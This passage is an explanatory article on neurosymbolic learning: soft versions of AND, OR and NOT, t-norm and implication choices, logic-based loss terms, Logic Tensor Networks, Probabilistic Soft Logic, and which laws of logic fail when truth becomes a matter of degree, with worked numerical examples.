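# Logic as a training signal for neural networks: learned AND, OR and NOT modules and soft-logic losses

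## What does it mean to train a neural network with logic?

Most neural networks learn from examples alone. People supply inputs, such as pictures, with the correct answers, and a training procedure adjusts the network until its outputs match. Training with logic also uses a rule about the subject, such as "if it is a raven, it is black", or a general law of reasoning, such as the law that "not not A" means the same as A. The procedure turns the rule or law into a number that shrinks as the network comes closer to satisfying it, and reduces that number along with the errors on the examples.

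Researchers train neural networks with logic in two main ways. Some train small networks to act as AND, OR and NOT. Others define these operations with fixed formulas and penalise the network when its outputs break a written rule. Both approaches belong to neurosymbolic learning, the field that combines neural networks with logical reasoning.

### How a network learns

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes numbers as input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, and produces numbers as output, such as 0.9 for "raven". The parameters determine the output for each input, and training is the search for good parameter values.

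That search needs a measure of error, called the loss. For a yes-or-no question, the usual choice is cross-entropy. If the network outputs p, the loss is −log p (natural logarithm) when the correct answer is yes and −log(1 − p) when it is no. When the correct answer is yes, an output of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.105, 0.5 gives 0.693 and 0.1 gives 2.303.

The gradient contains the slope of the loss for each parameter, which is how fast the loss changes when that parameter changes slightly. A gradient step moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Take a toy network with one parameter w and output p = σ(w·x), where the sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Let the input x be 1 for a picture of a raven, and let w start at 0. The output is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. The slope of the loss is −(1 − p) = −0.5, so raising w lowers the loss.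 A step of size 1 takes w to 0.5, the output to 0.62 and the loss to 0.474. Real training repeats such steps many times. Where the loss is flat, the slope is zero, so the parameters don't change and the network doesn't learn.

A loss can have more than one part. A regulariser is an extra term that grows as the network departs from some property its designer wants, and a weight λ sets how much the term counts:

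total loss = main loss + λ × regulariser

The most familiar regulariser is the sum of the squared parameters, which keeps them small and makes the network less likely to memorise its examples. In the toy network, with w = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, it adds 0.025 to the loss. Both ways of training with logic replace this regulariser with a logical term, and λ must still be chosen. In *Neural Logic Networks*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2019) raised the weight of their logical terms from zero. Performance improved at first, then dropped when the weight became too large. They suggest that strong regularisers leave the network too little freedom to fit its data.

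Words, products and logical variables are not numbers, as pixels are, so designers assign each one a list of numbers, called an embedding vector. Training adjusts these numbers like any other parameters. In *Injecting Logical Background Knowledge into Embeddings for Relation Extraction*, Rocktäschel, Singh and Riedel (2015) gave a vector of 100 numbers to each pair of names found in news text, and another to each relation, such as "is a professor at". To score whether a relation holds for a pair, their model multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, adds the results and applies the sigmoid. For example, the vectors (1, 2) and (0.5, 0.5) give a sum of 1.5 and a score of 0.82.

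### The connectives, and why they give no gradient

Propositional logic deals with statements that are either true or false and with a handful of words that join them. Let A stand for "it is a raven" and C for "it is black". NOT turns true into false and false into true. The other connectives work as follows:

| A: it is a raven | C: it is black | A and C | A or C | If A then C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
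| true | true | true | true | true |
| true | false | false | true | false |
| false | true | false | true | true |
| false | false | false | false | true |

The last column surprises many people, because only a raven that is not black breaks the rule. A black cat and a white swan don't break it, since neither is a raven. "If A then C" therefore has the same truth table as "not A, or C", and Shi and colleagues write their implications in that form. The general rule about ravens becomes one such statement for each picture, and the rule holds when all the statements are true.

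A tautology is a statement that is true whether its parts are true or false. One example is "it is a raven or it is not a raven". Another is the claim that "if it is a raven, it is black" is equivalent to "if it is not black, it is not a raven". Tautologies carry no information about birds, but they make reasoning dependable, so they can be used to test any substitute for the ordinary connectives. Medina Grespan, Gupta and Srikumar (2021), in *Evaluating Relaxations of Logic for Neural Networks*, set the standard that a tautology should keep the value 1 for every possible input.

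The ordinary connectives need substitutes because gradient descent cannot use them. Suppose that for one picture the network outputs 0.9 for "raven" and 0.4 for "black". Rounded to true and false, these outputs describe a raven that is not black, so the rule that ravens are black is false. Raising the second output to 0.41 changes nothing after rounding. The rule's truth value stays false until that output crosses 0.5, then jumps to true. Its slope is zero on either side of the jump and undefined at the jump, so it gives no direction in which to move the parameters.

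The remedy is a relaxation that keeps the outputs as truth degrees between 0 (false) and 1 (true) and replaces the true-or-false connectives with functions that accept and return truth degrees. These functions must match the truth table when every input is exactly 0 or 1. They can differ for inputs in between, and the choice of function affects training.

A truth degree of 0.4 for "black" can mean that the bird is dark grey, and so black to some extent, or that the bird is definitely either black or not and the network assigns a 40% probability to black. Rocktäschel and colleagues and Medina Grespan and colleagues treat their numbers as probabilities. Fuzzy logic, the best-known use of truth degrees, is a theory of vagueness, and its numbers are not probabilities. Much of the arithmetic is the same under both interpretations, so they are easy to confuse.

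### Learned operators and fixed operators

With fixed operators, the designer chooses a formula for each connective, usually starting from a t-norm, a soft version of AND that keeps some of its basic properties. Rocktäschel and colleagues give "if A then C" the value 1 − a(1 − c), where a and c are the truth degrees of A and C. For the raven picture, this is 1 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.46. The logic penalty is minus the natural logarithm of this value, or −ln(0.46) ≈ 0.78. Raising the output for "black" from 0.4 to 0.41 lowers the penalty to 0.76, although the same change made no difference to the rounded verdict. Lowering the output for "raven" also reduces the penalty, and the formula does not show which of the two outputs was wrong.

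The formula has no trainable parts, so all the learning takes place in the network that recognises ravens and blackness. The penalty depends only on that network's outputs and does not require anyone to label the picture.

Learned operators make the connectives trainable. Shi and colleagues represent each statement as an embedding vector, and AND, OR and NOT as operator modules, which are small neural networks that take in vectors and return a vector. To evaluate the raven rule as "not A, or C", the program passes the vector for A through the NOT module, passes the result and the vector for C through the OR module, and compares the output with a fixed vector that stands for "true". The similarity, a number between 0 and 1, is the truth degree of the whole rule.

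Before training, the modules are arbitrary functions, and the one labelled NOT does not compute negation. Training adjusts the modules using two kinds of loss term. The main loss compares the network's predicted truth values for whole expressions with the known values. Logical regularisers add a penalty when a module breaks a law of logic, for instance when applying NOT twice does not return the original vector.

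A logic penalty and a logical regulariser are similar terms in the total loss, but they encode different knowledge. The penalty encodes a claim about ravens, which somebody has to know in advance and which may be wrong (albino ravens exist). Because the regulariser encodes a logical law that applies to any subject, the system has to learn about ravens from the data. Shi and colleagues used their modules to recommend products, a task for which writing the rules by hand would be impractical. They turned each customer's history into expressions of the form "if the customer liked this and disliked that, then the customer will like the next item", labelled each one true or false according to what happened, and trained the network to find the regularities.

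When the operators are fixed, a formula defines OR, and the concern is whether the rule is right and whether the network satisfies it in the intended way. If the operators are learned, it is an open question whether the OR module computes anything like OR.

### Why anyone would want this

*Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and Lukasiewicz, 2022), a survey of the field, gives three reasons to train neural networks with logic: better performance, learning from less data, and outputs that comply with what people already know.

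Logic rules can reduce the need for labelled data, even when there are no labels at all. Rocktäschel and colleagues wanted to fill in a database of facts from newspaper text, including relations for which the model had no known facts to train on. Without rules, their model scored 0.01 on mean average precision, a measure from 0 to 1 of how well a system ranks true facts above false ones. Applying the rules by deduction alone scored 0.23, and training on the facts and a rule loss together scored 0.52. The rules were simple, along the lines of "if the text calls x a co-founder of y, then x is among the founders of y". The researchers picked 36 good ones by hand from rules produced by a model that had seen the complete training data. The experiment therefore shows how much rules can help a network that lacks labels, but gives much less evidence about how hard it is to obtain the rules.

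In other settings, the rules are known from the start. Every shark is a fish, for example, but a network with separate outputs for "shark" and "fish" can give 0.9 to "shark" and 0.3 to "fish". Giunchiglia and colleagues use this example to explain output constraints. In safety-critical work, such rules are requirements, and an inconsistent answer can matter more than an inaccurate one. A penalty discourages violations during training but, as the survey notes, cannot guarantee that the trained network obeys the rule.

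Stronger methods build the rule into the output. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the example that a car can move forward if the light is green and the road is clear. Its main method gives zero probability to any combination of outputs that violates the rule. A mistaken rule can therefore make a correct answer impossible to predict, whereas the same mistake in a penalty only biases the training. This risk matters in the paper because language models draft the formulas from plain descriptions, a job that has usually needed an expert.

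There is also evidence that a network doesn't always need to be given the rules. In *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity*, Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt (2026) generated artificial tasks and the rules that govern them. On the tasks with true-or-false outputs, a model that never received the rules was the most accurate and almost never broke them. Every training example in these tasks obeyed the rules, so the labels already contained the information a penalty would have added. Where labels are scarce, a network has less chance to learn that information from them.

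### A short history

The link between neurons and logic is older than the training of networks. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, McCulloch and Pitts (1943) treated a neuron's firing as a proposition, because a neuron either fires or does not. A neuron that needs two incoming signals to fire computes AND if each of two inputs supplies one signal, and OR if each supplies two. An inhibitory connection allows it to compute "this and not that". McCulloch and Pitts proved that nets of such neurons can compute a whole class of logical expressions, and as an example designed a net for the illusion in which a brief touch of cold feels warm. They worked out the connections by hand and assumed that the net's structure stays fixed.

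Łukasiewicz and Tarski had studied logics with infinitely many truth values since the 1920s, and Zadeh (1965), in *Fuzzy Sets*, applied the idea to classes without sharp borders. In the class of numbers "much greater than 1", Zadeh gave 10 a membership grade of 0.2, 100 a grade of 0.95 and 500 a grade of 1. He defined intersection as the smaller of two grades, union as the larger, and complement as 1 minus the grade. These operations are soft versions of AND, OR and NOT, and Zadeh noted that the grades can be read as truth values. He also wrote that the notion of a fuzzy set is "completely nonstatistical in nature".

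Giunchiglia and colleagues trace the practice of putting rules into trainable networks back to 1989, when Shavlik and Towell built a set of rules into a network's connections, with facts as input neurons and conclusions as output neurons. In 2012 Diligenti and colleagues turned logical formulas into a regulariser, at first for kernel machines, an older kind of learning model. Rule losses for neural models and embeddings followed from about 2015, and Rocktäschel and colleagues were among the first to use them. *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2017) listed half a dozen more, and objected that logical sentences "lose their precise meaning" under soft operators.

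Learned operators appeared in 2019. In July, *Neural Logic Rule Layers* (2019) introduced trainable layers that represent negation, AND and OR by restricting the network's parameters, and in October Shi and colleagues published their operator modules. *Neural Logic Reasoning* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2020) presented the modules again as the Logic-Integrated Neural Network, with the same regularisers and a new main loss for ranking products.

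## How does a soft version of AND, OR and NOT turn a rule into a training penalty?

### Soft AND, OR and NOT

Designers usually build the soft connectives from a t-norm (short for "triangular norm"), a soft version of AND. Formally, a t-norm is a function T that takes two truth degrees, returns one, and satisfies four axioms:

- Commutativity: T(a, b) = T(b, a), so the order of the inputs does not matter.
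- Associativity: T(a, T(b, c)) = T(T(a, b), c), so the grouping does not matter.
- Monotonicity: T(a, b) never falls when a or b rises.
- Identity: T(a, 1) = a, so adding a certainly true statement changes nothing.

Under these axioms, T matches the ordinary truth table when both inputs are 0 or 1. The result also never exceeds either input, because T(a, b) cannot be larger than T(a, 1), which is a. Infinitely many functions satisfy the axioms, and they differ only when both inputs are strictly between 0 and 1. Medina Grespan and colleagues list the Gödel, product and Łukasiewicz t-norms as the three most common in work on neural networks.

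All three usually come with the same NOT, 1 − a. The formula for OR then follows from De Morgan's law, since "A or B" means the same as "not (not A and not B)". In symbols, the t-conorm that matches T is S(a, b) = 1 − T(1 − a, 1 − b).

| | AND | OR | NOT | 0.8 AND 0.3 | 0.8 OR 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | min(a, b) | max(a, b) | 1 − a | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Product | ab | a + b − ab | 1 − a | 0.24 | 0.86 |
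| Łukasiewicz | max(0, a + b − 1) | min(1, a + b) | 1 − a | 0.1 | 1 |

The Gödel operators are the ones Zadeh used for fuzzy sets. The product operators give the probabilities of "both" and "at least one" for two independent events. The Łukasiewicz AND adds up how far each input falls short of 1. Here the shortfalls of 0.2 and 0.7 add up to 0.9, which leaves 0.1. Each set of operators breaks some law of ordinary logic. With the product operators, for example, "it is a raven or it is not a raven" gets only 0.84 when "raven" is 0.8.

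### Two ways to soften "if A then C"

One option is to write the rule as "not A, or C" and replace NOT and OR with their soft versions. This gives an S-implication, S(1 − a, c), where S is the soft OR and a and c are the truth degrees of A and C.

An R-implication is instead based on the way people infer C from A and "if A then C". The conditional should be as true as possible without justifying a higher truth degree for C than C has. If A and C have truth degrees a and c, the truth degree of the conditional is the largest b for which T(a, b) does not exceed c, where T is the t-norm. Suppose a network gives a picture 0.8 for "raven" and 0.3 for "black". With the product t-norm, "if raven then black" has a truth degree of 0.375, because that is the largest b for which 0.8 × b does not exceed 0.3.

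Van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020) compare many such formulas in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*. The table shows the five that matter most here, with each formula's value for this picture and the negative natural logarithm of that value.

| Implication | Type | Formula | Value | −ln(value) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kleene-Dienes | S, from Gödel | max(1 − a, c) | 0.3 | 1.20 |
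| Reichenbach | S, from product | 1 − a + ac | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Gödel | R, from Gödel | 1 if a ≤ c, otherwise c | 0.3 | 1.20 |
| Goguen | R, from product | 1 if a ≤ c, otherwise c/a | 0.375 | 0.98 |
| Łukasiewicz | S and R, from Łukasiewicz | min(1, 1 − a + c) | 0.5 | 0.69 |

None of the five values rises when "raven" rises, and none falls when "black" rises. Rocktäschel and colleagues used the Reichenbach implication for their rules.

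The choice between Goguen and Reichenbach affects when the penalty disappears. If the network raises "black" to 0.8, the same as "raven", the Goguen value is 1 and there is no penalty. The Reichenbach value is 0.84, which leaves a penalty of 0.17. The two also differ when "raven" is unlikely. For a white swan with 0.1 for "raven" and 0.05 for "black", Reichenbach gives 0.905, close to the "true" that ordinary logic gives to any picture without a raven. Goguen gives 0.5, because it depends on the ratio of the two outputs, so the penalty is 0.69.

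### From the rule to a loss

Take the rule "for every picture, if it shows a raven, it shows something black", and three pictures without labels. The recipe begins with the network's outputs, which serve as truth degrees:

| | Raven | Black | Rule (Reichenbach) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.44 |
| Picture 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.90 |
| Picture 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.92 |

The program then evaluates the formula for each picture, from the inside out. Van Krieken and colleagues work through a rule with more connectives than the raven rule: every part of a chair is a cushion or an armrest. For a picture with two objects, the network gives 0.9 to "object 1 is a chair", 0.95 to "object 2 is part of object 1", 0.5 to "object 2 is a cushion" and 0.1 to "object 2 is an armrest". With product operators, the condition "a chair, and a part of it" is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, and the conclusion "cushion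 or armrest" is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.55. The Reichenbach implication combines them into 1 − 0.855 + 0.855 × 0.55 ≈ 0.615.

A function called the aggregator then combines the results for all the examples into one truth degree for "for every picture". "For all" is like a long AND, so any t-norm can serve as the aggregator when applied repeatedly. For the three raven pictures, the Gödel t-norm gives the minimum, 0.44, and the product t-norm gives 0.364. Designers can also use a plain average, here 0.753, which a single bad case lowers less. In the chair example, the rule covers all four ordered pairs of objects, including each object paired with itself. The other three pairs score almost 1, so the product for the whole rule is 0.612.

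Finally, the program turns the truth degree v into a loss that falls as v rises. Common choices are −v, 1 − v and −ln v. The first two differ only by a constant, so they have the same gradient. The logarithmic loss has a steeper gradient when a rule is badly broken. Raising v from 0.04 to 0.05 lowers −ln v by 0.22, while raising it from 0.44 to 0.45 lowers it by only 0.02. With the product aggregator, the logarithmic loss for the raven pictures is −ln(0.364) = 1.01, which is the sum of the three separate losses (0.82, 0.11 and 0.08). The program then multiplies the loss by λ and adds it to the main loss.

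Gradient descent then works backwards through the same formula. In the chair example, the slope of the truth degree is 0.77 for "object 2 is a cushion" and 0.43 for "object 2 is an armrest", so training pushes hardest towards "cushion". A person who knew the rule but had no label for the object might make the same correction, because the network had already given "cushion" the higher score. The slope for "object 1 is a chair" is −0.43, so the penalty also lowers the network's confidence that object 1 is a chair.

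With a large data set, the program usually applies the rule to a small random batch at each step. Van Krieken and colleagues note that the truth degree of "for all" then varies from batch to batch.

### Ordinary training as a special case

Labels fit the same recipe. The label "yes" on a picture amounts to the statement "this is a raven", with truth degree p, the network's output. The label "no" amounts to "this is not a raven", with truth degree 1 − p. A labelled data set is one long AND of such statements, and the product t-norm gives it the truth degree

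v = (product of pᵢ over the "yes" pictures) × (product of 1 − pᵢ over the "no" pictures).

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so

−log v = −(sum of log pᵢ over the "yes" pictures) − (sum of log(1 − pᵢ) over the "no" pictures).

This is the cross-entropy loss, summed over the data set. For instance, outputs of 0.9 on a raven and 0.2 on a swan give v = 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The loss is 0.33, with 0.11 from the raven and 0.22 from the swan. With more than two classes, the probability of the correct class replaces p.

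The derivation puts labels and rules on the same scale. With the product operators and a logarithm, a rule with truth degree 0.44 adds exactly the same penalty as a labelled raven to which the network gives 0.44. Medina Grespan and colleagues use this to train on both at once, combining labelled images of handwritten digits with a rule about unlabelled pairs: if the first image shows y₁ and the second shows y₂, then the last digit of their sum is that of y₁ + y₂. The rule and the digit network together trained a separate network to predict sums without any labelled sums. They still found it important to give the rules their own weight, which they chose by testing on held-out data.

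Other t-norms turn the same labels into quite different losses. With the Gödel AND, only the worst example affects the loss. The Łukasiewicz AND adds up how far each example falls short of 1 and subtracts the total from 1, with a minimum result of 0. A thousand examples at 0.99 each have a total shortfall of 10, so their combined truth degree is 0 even though the network is almost right about every example.

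### Logic Tensor Networks

The raven rule concerns one picture at a time. Rules about relations between things need first-order logic, which adds objects, relations, "for all" and "there exists" to the connectives. Logic Tensor Networks (LTN) is a framework for training neural networks on such rules. Serafini and d'Avila Garcez introduced it in *Logic Tensor Networks* (2016) without choosing a particular t-norm. A later paper with the same main title, *Logic Tensor Networks* (Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2020), gives the fullest account and uses the product operators and the Reichenbach implication.

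In LTN, every symbol in a rule stands for something numerical. An object is a vector of measured features, such as pixels, or a learned embedding. A property or relation is a function, usually a neural network, that takes vectors and returns a truth degree. A variable stands for a list of examples. One of the paper's rules is "if x smokes and x is a friend of y, then y smokes". If the list for x has three people and the list for y has two, the program computes a grid of six truth degrees, one for each pair. The aggregators then reduce the grid to a single number.

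LTN's aggregators are generalised means with an adjustable exponent p of at least 1:

for all: 1 − (average of (1 − aᵢ)^p)^(1/p)

there exists: (average of aᵢ^p)^(1/p)

When p is 1, "for all" and "there exists" are both the plain average. As p grows, "for all" approaches the minimum and "there exists" approaches the maximum. For the three raven pictures, "for all" is 0.753 with p = 1 and 0.668 with p = 2, and it approaches 0.44 as p increases. The designer can therefore use p to set how much exceptions lower a rule's score.

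The scores for all the rules are then combined into one overall satisfaction score, usually with the "for all" formula, and the loss is 1 minus that score. *LTNtorch* (Carraro, Serafini and Aiolli, 2024) gives the example of a classifier that learns from the rules that every picture labelled "dog" shows a dog and that no picture labelled "cat" does. If the network outputs 0.9 and 0.6 for two dogs, and 0.2 and 0.1 for two cats, then with p = 2 throughout, the dog rule scores 0.71, the cat rule 0.84 and the two combined 0.77, so the loss is 0.23. There is no separate main loss because the rules already include the labels.

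"For all" can also be misleading when most examples have nothing to do with the rule. Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues give an example with three objects, for which the rule's conclusion has truth degrees of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8. The rule's condition is false for the first object and true for the other two. An implication with a false condition counts as true, so the first object gets the value 1 and the average is 0.83. A "guarded" quantifier leaves that object out and averages the other two, which gives 0.75. In a collection with few ravens, an ordinary "for all" would give the raven rule a high score because most of the pictures show something else. The guard needs a yes or no for each object, such as a known label, so it cannot replace the implication when the network has to work out which pictures show ravens.

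The aggregator can also determine whether a network learns from its labels. In *logLTN*, Badreddine, Serafini and Spranger (2023) trained a network to name objects in photographs and to recognise which objects were parts of others. Only 5% of the training data had labels. Three formulas encoded the labels, and 57 others stated facts about parts, for example that a cap belongs to a bottle. With p = 2, the network broke the rules about parts only 1,196 times on average, but it named just 1.9% of objects correctly. The aggregator had treated the three label formulas as outliers, and the network put nearly everything into classes with few rules, such as "background". With the paper's own method, the network named 55.5% of objects correctly but broke the rules 10,708 times. A low count of broken rules is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned its task.

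That method, logLTN, works with logarithms throughout. AND becomes addition, OR becomes a smooth version of the maximum, and "for all" becomes the average of the logarithms. The average matters because a sum gives more weight to rules that cover more examples. In a test with 801 tissue samples and five clusters, one rule required every cluster to contain at least one sample. That rule covered only the five clusters, while other rules covered hundreds of samples. Agreement between the clusters and the true cancer types was 0.36 with sums and 0.71 with averages, where 1 is perfect.

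In August 2026, *sLTN* (Rinaldi and Serafini) extended LTN to rules about time, sequences and networks of connected items. In one example, a digit gradually appears in a video, and the rule is that a digit complete in one frame must also be complete in the next. Recent applications of LTN use the logic loss in different ways. *Boosting zero-shot learning through neuro-symbolic integration* (2026) combines labels and background knowledge about image classes in one satisfaction score and trains on 1 minus that score. *Logic Tensor Network-Enhanced Generative Adversarial Network* (2026) trains a network that generates data, and adds the logic loss to the usual loss for failing to fool a second network.

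### Probabilistic Soft Logic

Probabilistic Soft Logic (PSL) uses the Łukasiewicz operators. Bach, Broecheler and colleagues (2015), in *Hinge-Loss Markov Random Fields and Probabilistic Soft Logic*, describe it as a language in which users write if-then rules and give each one a weight. The program applies each rule to every suitable combination of objects and charges a penalty equal to the rule's "distance to satisfaction", which is 1 minus its Łukasiewicz truth degree. For the raven rule, this simplifies to

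max(0, a − c).

If "raven" scores 0.8 and "black" scores 0.3, the penalty is 0.5. The penalty is zero when "black" scores at least as high as "raven", and otherwise it equals the difference between the two scores. This function is called a hinge.

Rules with more conditions also produce hinges. One of the paper's examples is "if the first person is a friend of the second, and the second of the third, then the third is a friend of the first". With a weight of 3 and a squared hinge, the penalty is 3 × max(0, y₁ + y₂ − y₃ − 1)², where y₁, y₂ and y₃ are the truth degrees of the three friendships. For values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the penalty is 3 × 0.4² = 0.48. Users can also make a rule absolute, so that the program considers only solutions that satisfy it.

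Squaring the hinges matters when evidence conflicts. Suppose one source supports a statement at 0.9, another supports a rival statement at 0.6, and an absolute rule says that their truth degrees cannot sum to more than 1. With plain hinges, the first statement can take any value from 0.4 to 0.9, with the rival taking the remainder, and all these splits are equally good, even those that favour the rival. With squared hinges, the only best answer is 0.65 for the first statement and 0.35 for the rival.

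In its original form, PSL searches directly, without a neural network, for the unknown truth degrees that minimise the weighted sum of penalties. The truth degrees of facts that users supply stay fixed. Hinges make this search convex, so it cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best. When the truth degrees come from a neural network, the penalties are still convex in its outputs, but training adjusts the network's parameters, so the guarantee no longer applies.

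Bach and colleagues also proved that the same minimisation arises from a problem in which every statement is strictly true or false and the aim is to satisfy as much of the total rule weight as possible. Finding the best truth values can take impractically long, but solving the soft version and then randomly setting each statement to true or false, with odds based on its truth degree, achieves on average at least three quarters of the best possible weight. The Łukasiewicz truth degrees can therefore represent degrees of vagueness or serve as a guide to guessing definite answers.

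*NeuPSL* (Pryor, Dickens and colleagues, 2022) connects PSL to neural networks by letting a network supply some of the truth degrees. In its example, a network identifies the animal in one photograph, and other information suggests that a second photograph shows the same animal. A weighted rule then applies the same species label to the second photograph. Training adjusts both the network and the rule weights. Unlike a logic penalty used only in training, the rules also affect each prediction, because the program still searches for the truth degrees with the lowest total penalty. *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (2024) rewrites that search as a quadratic program, a standard type of optimisation problem, in a form that guarantees usable gradients for both the network and the rule weights.

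## Which laws of logic fail when truth becomes a matter of degree?

In ordinary logic, "A and A" means the same as A (idempotence), and "A and not A" is always false (non-contradiction). Every t-norm (a soft AND) breaks at least one of these laws when paired with a continuous negation.

### Why no t-norm keeps both laws

Suppose a t-norm T satisfies idempotence, so that T(x, x) = x for every truth degree x. Take any two truth degrees with x ≤ y. Monotonicity and the identity axiom give

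x = T(x, x) ≤ T(x, y) ≤ T(x, 1) = x.

The chain of inequalities starts and ends at x, so T(x, y) equals x, the smaller of the two inputs. Because T is commutative, it also equals the smaller input when x is the larger. The minimum is therefore the only idempotent t-norm.

Let N be a continuous negation, with N(0) = 1 and N(1) = 0. Since N(x) − x falls from 1 at x = 0 to −1 at x = 1, it must be zero at some value e in between, where N(e) = e. For the usual negation, 1 − x, e is 0.5. When A has truth degree e, so does "not A", and the minimum gives "A and not A" the truth degree e, which is more than 0. The minimum, which is the only idempotent t-norm, therefore breaks non-contradiction.

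A soft AND, T, receives only two numbers, with no information about which formulas they came from. If a network gives 0.5 to "raven", then "not raven" is also 0.5. "Raven and raven" and "raven and not raven" therefore both become T(0.5, 0.5), which would have to be 0.5 under idempotence and 0 under the law of non-contradiction. Computing the exact probability of the whole formula avoids the problem because that method uses the formula's truth table.

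The three common t-norms break different laws of classical logic. When "raven" is 0.8, the Gödel AND correctly gives 0.8 for "raven and raven", but gives 0.2 instead of 0 for "raven and not raven". The Łukasiewicz AND always gives 0 for the contradiction, but gives 0.6 instead of 0.8 for "raven and raven". The product breaks both laws, giving 0.64 for "raven and raven" and 0.16 for "raven and not raven".

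The proof doesn't apply to a discontinuous negation. Logicians often pair the Gödel and product t-norms with a NOT that returns 1 when its input is exactly 0, and 0 otherwise. This makes "A and not A" always 0, but double negation fails because NOT turns 0.3 into 0, and then 0 into 1. This NOT is also flat except for one jump, so it provides no useful gradient for training. Medina Grespan and colleagues replaced it with 1 − a, where a is the input, for that reason.

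### The same rule, written in two ways

When a law fails, two formulas that mean the same thing can receive different losses. If P has truth degree p, the product t-norm gives "P and P" the degree p², and the loss −ln(p²) is twice −ln p. Writing a statement twice therefore doubles its penalty, just as doubling λ would.

The difference between "P and P" and P matters in practice because people split long rules into short ones. Suppose the network gives a picture 0.5 for "raven" and 0 for both "black" and "feathered". With the product operators and the Reichenbach implication, the rule "if it is a raven, it is black and feathered" has truth degree 0.5 and a penalty of 0.69. Split into two rules, the same knowledge has truth degree 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and a penalty of 1.39.

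Rewording a rule can also change which output gets corrected. The Reichenbach and Łukasiewicz implications give the raven rule the same value as its equivalent, "if it is not black, it is not a raven", but the Goguen implication does not. The table shows the Goguen results for a picture with 0.8 for "raven" and 0.3 for "black".

| Wording | Truth degree | Penalty | Slope for "raven" | Slope for "black" |
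|---|---|---|---|---|
| If raven, then black | 0.375 | 0.98 | 1.25 | −3.33 |
| If not black, then not raven | 0.286 | 1.25 | 5.00 | −1.43 |

Training mainly raises the truth value of "black" under the first wording and mainly lowers that of "raven" under the other. A designer who treats the two sentences as interchangeable therefore chooses between these effects without noticing.

A law about "for all" can fail too. *Logic of Differentiable Logics* (Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2023) compared six differentiable logics, which are formal languages with a translation from formulas into losses, and interpreted "for all" as the worst case. In ordinary logic, "every picture is sharp and bright" means the same as "every picture is sharp, and every picture is bright". Suppose one picture scores 0.5 for sharp and 1 for bright, and another scores 1 and 0.5. With the product AND, which multiplies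 scores, each picture gets 0.5 for "sharp and bright", so the first sentence gets 0.5. The second gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, because the lowest score is 0.5 for both sharp and bright. Of the six logics, only the one with the Gödel operators always gives both sentences the same score.

### Measuring how much logic survives

Medina Grespan and colleagues measure how close a relaxation comes to keeping a tautology at 1. They average the tautology's truth degree over all possible inputs by integrating it over each input from 0 to 1. They call this average the tautology's consistency, and a perfect score is 1.

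Take "A implies A" under S-Product, their name for the product operators with the Reichenbach implication. The formula 1 − a + ac becomes 1 − a + a², because both sides of the implication are A. The integral is

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6 ≈ 0.83.

R-Product, which uses the Goguen implication instead, scores 1. Every other R-implication also scores 1, because T(a, 1) = a makes 1 the largest b for which T(a, b) does not exceed a.

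The researchers tested axioms from which other tautologies follow, along with a set of elementary laws from Russell and Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica*. These rows show the contrasts:

| Tautology | S-Gödel | S-Product | R-Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P or not P | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1 |
| If P, then Q implies P | 0.79 | 0.92 | 1 | 1 |
| P is equivalent to "not not P" | 0.75 | 0.70 | 1 | 1 |
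| P is equivalent to "P and P" | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| "P is equivalent to Q" is equivalent to "not P is equivalent to not Q" | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 1 |

Łukasiewicz and R-Product preserve tautologies best. Of the 16 tautologies in the published list, Łukasiewicz scores 1 on 12 and R-Product on 8, while S-Gödel and S-Product never reach 1. Three of the four that Łukasiewicz misses combine a statement with itself, as in "P and P" or "P or P".

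The scores for equivalences need care because they mix failures of the law being tested with failures of the implication used to express it. S-Product scores only 0.70 for double negation, even though its NOT satisfies the law exactly, because 1 − (1 − p) = p. The low score comes from the implication, since "P is equivalent to P" also scores 0.70. Similarly, Gödel and Łukasiewicz both score 0.75 on idempotence, although only the Gödel AND satisfies that law exactly.

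One of the paper's more reassuring results has a similar weakness. A labelled data set is a long AND, so it matters whether a long AND is equivalent to itself. Under S-Product, an AND of n separate statements scores

1 − 2/2ⁿ + 3/3ⁿ − 2/4ⁿ + 1/5ⁿ.

When P is a conjunction of statements with random truth degrees, "P is equivalent to P" has an average truth degree under S-Product of 0.70 for one statement, 0.75 for two and 0.998 for ten. Medina Grespan and colleagues conclude that large data sets are essentially self-consistent under S-Product. But the product of ten random truth degrees averages about 0.001, so the near-perfect score mostly measures the truth of "false is equivalent to false". It gives little information about a network that has learned to fit its data.

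Fuzzy translations can score a true arithmetic statement as less than fully true, as Ślusarz and colleagues show with "5 is not at most 3". These translations score a comparison by how far apart the numbers are, so in their example "5 is at most 3" gets 0.75 and its negation gets 0.25. But they also prove that, for the Gödel and product operators, any formula that scores exactly 1 is provable in a standard proof system.

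### Shadow-lifting

Laws of logic can also conflict with what a learning procedure needs. *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks* (Varnai and Dimarogonas, 2020) studies robots that learn to meet requirements about time, such as visiting two places every few seconds, expressed in a language called signal temporal logic (STL). STL scores can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. A positive score means the robot meets the requirement, a negative score means it doesn't, and the size of the score is the margin.

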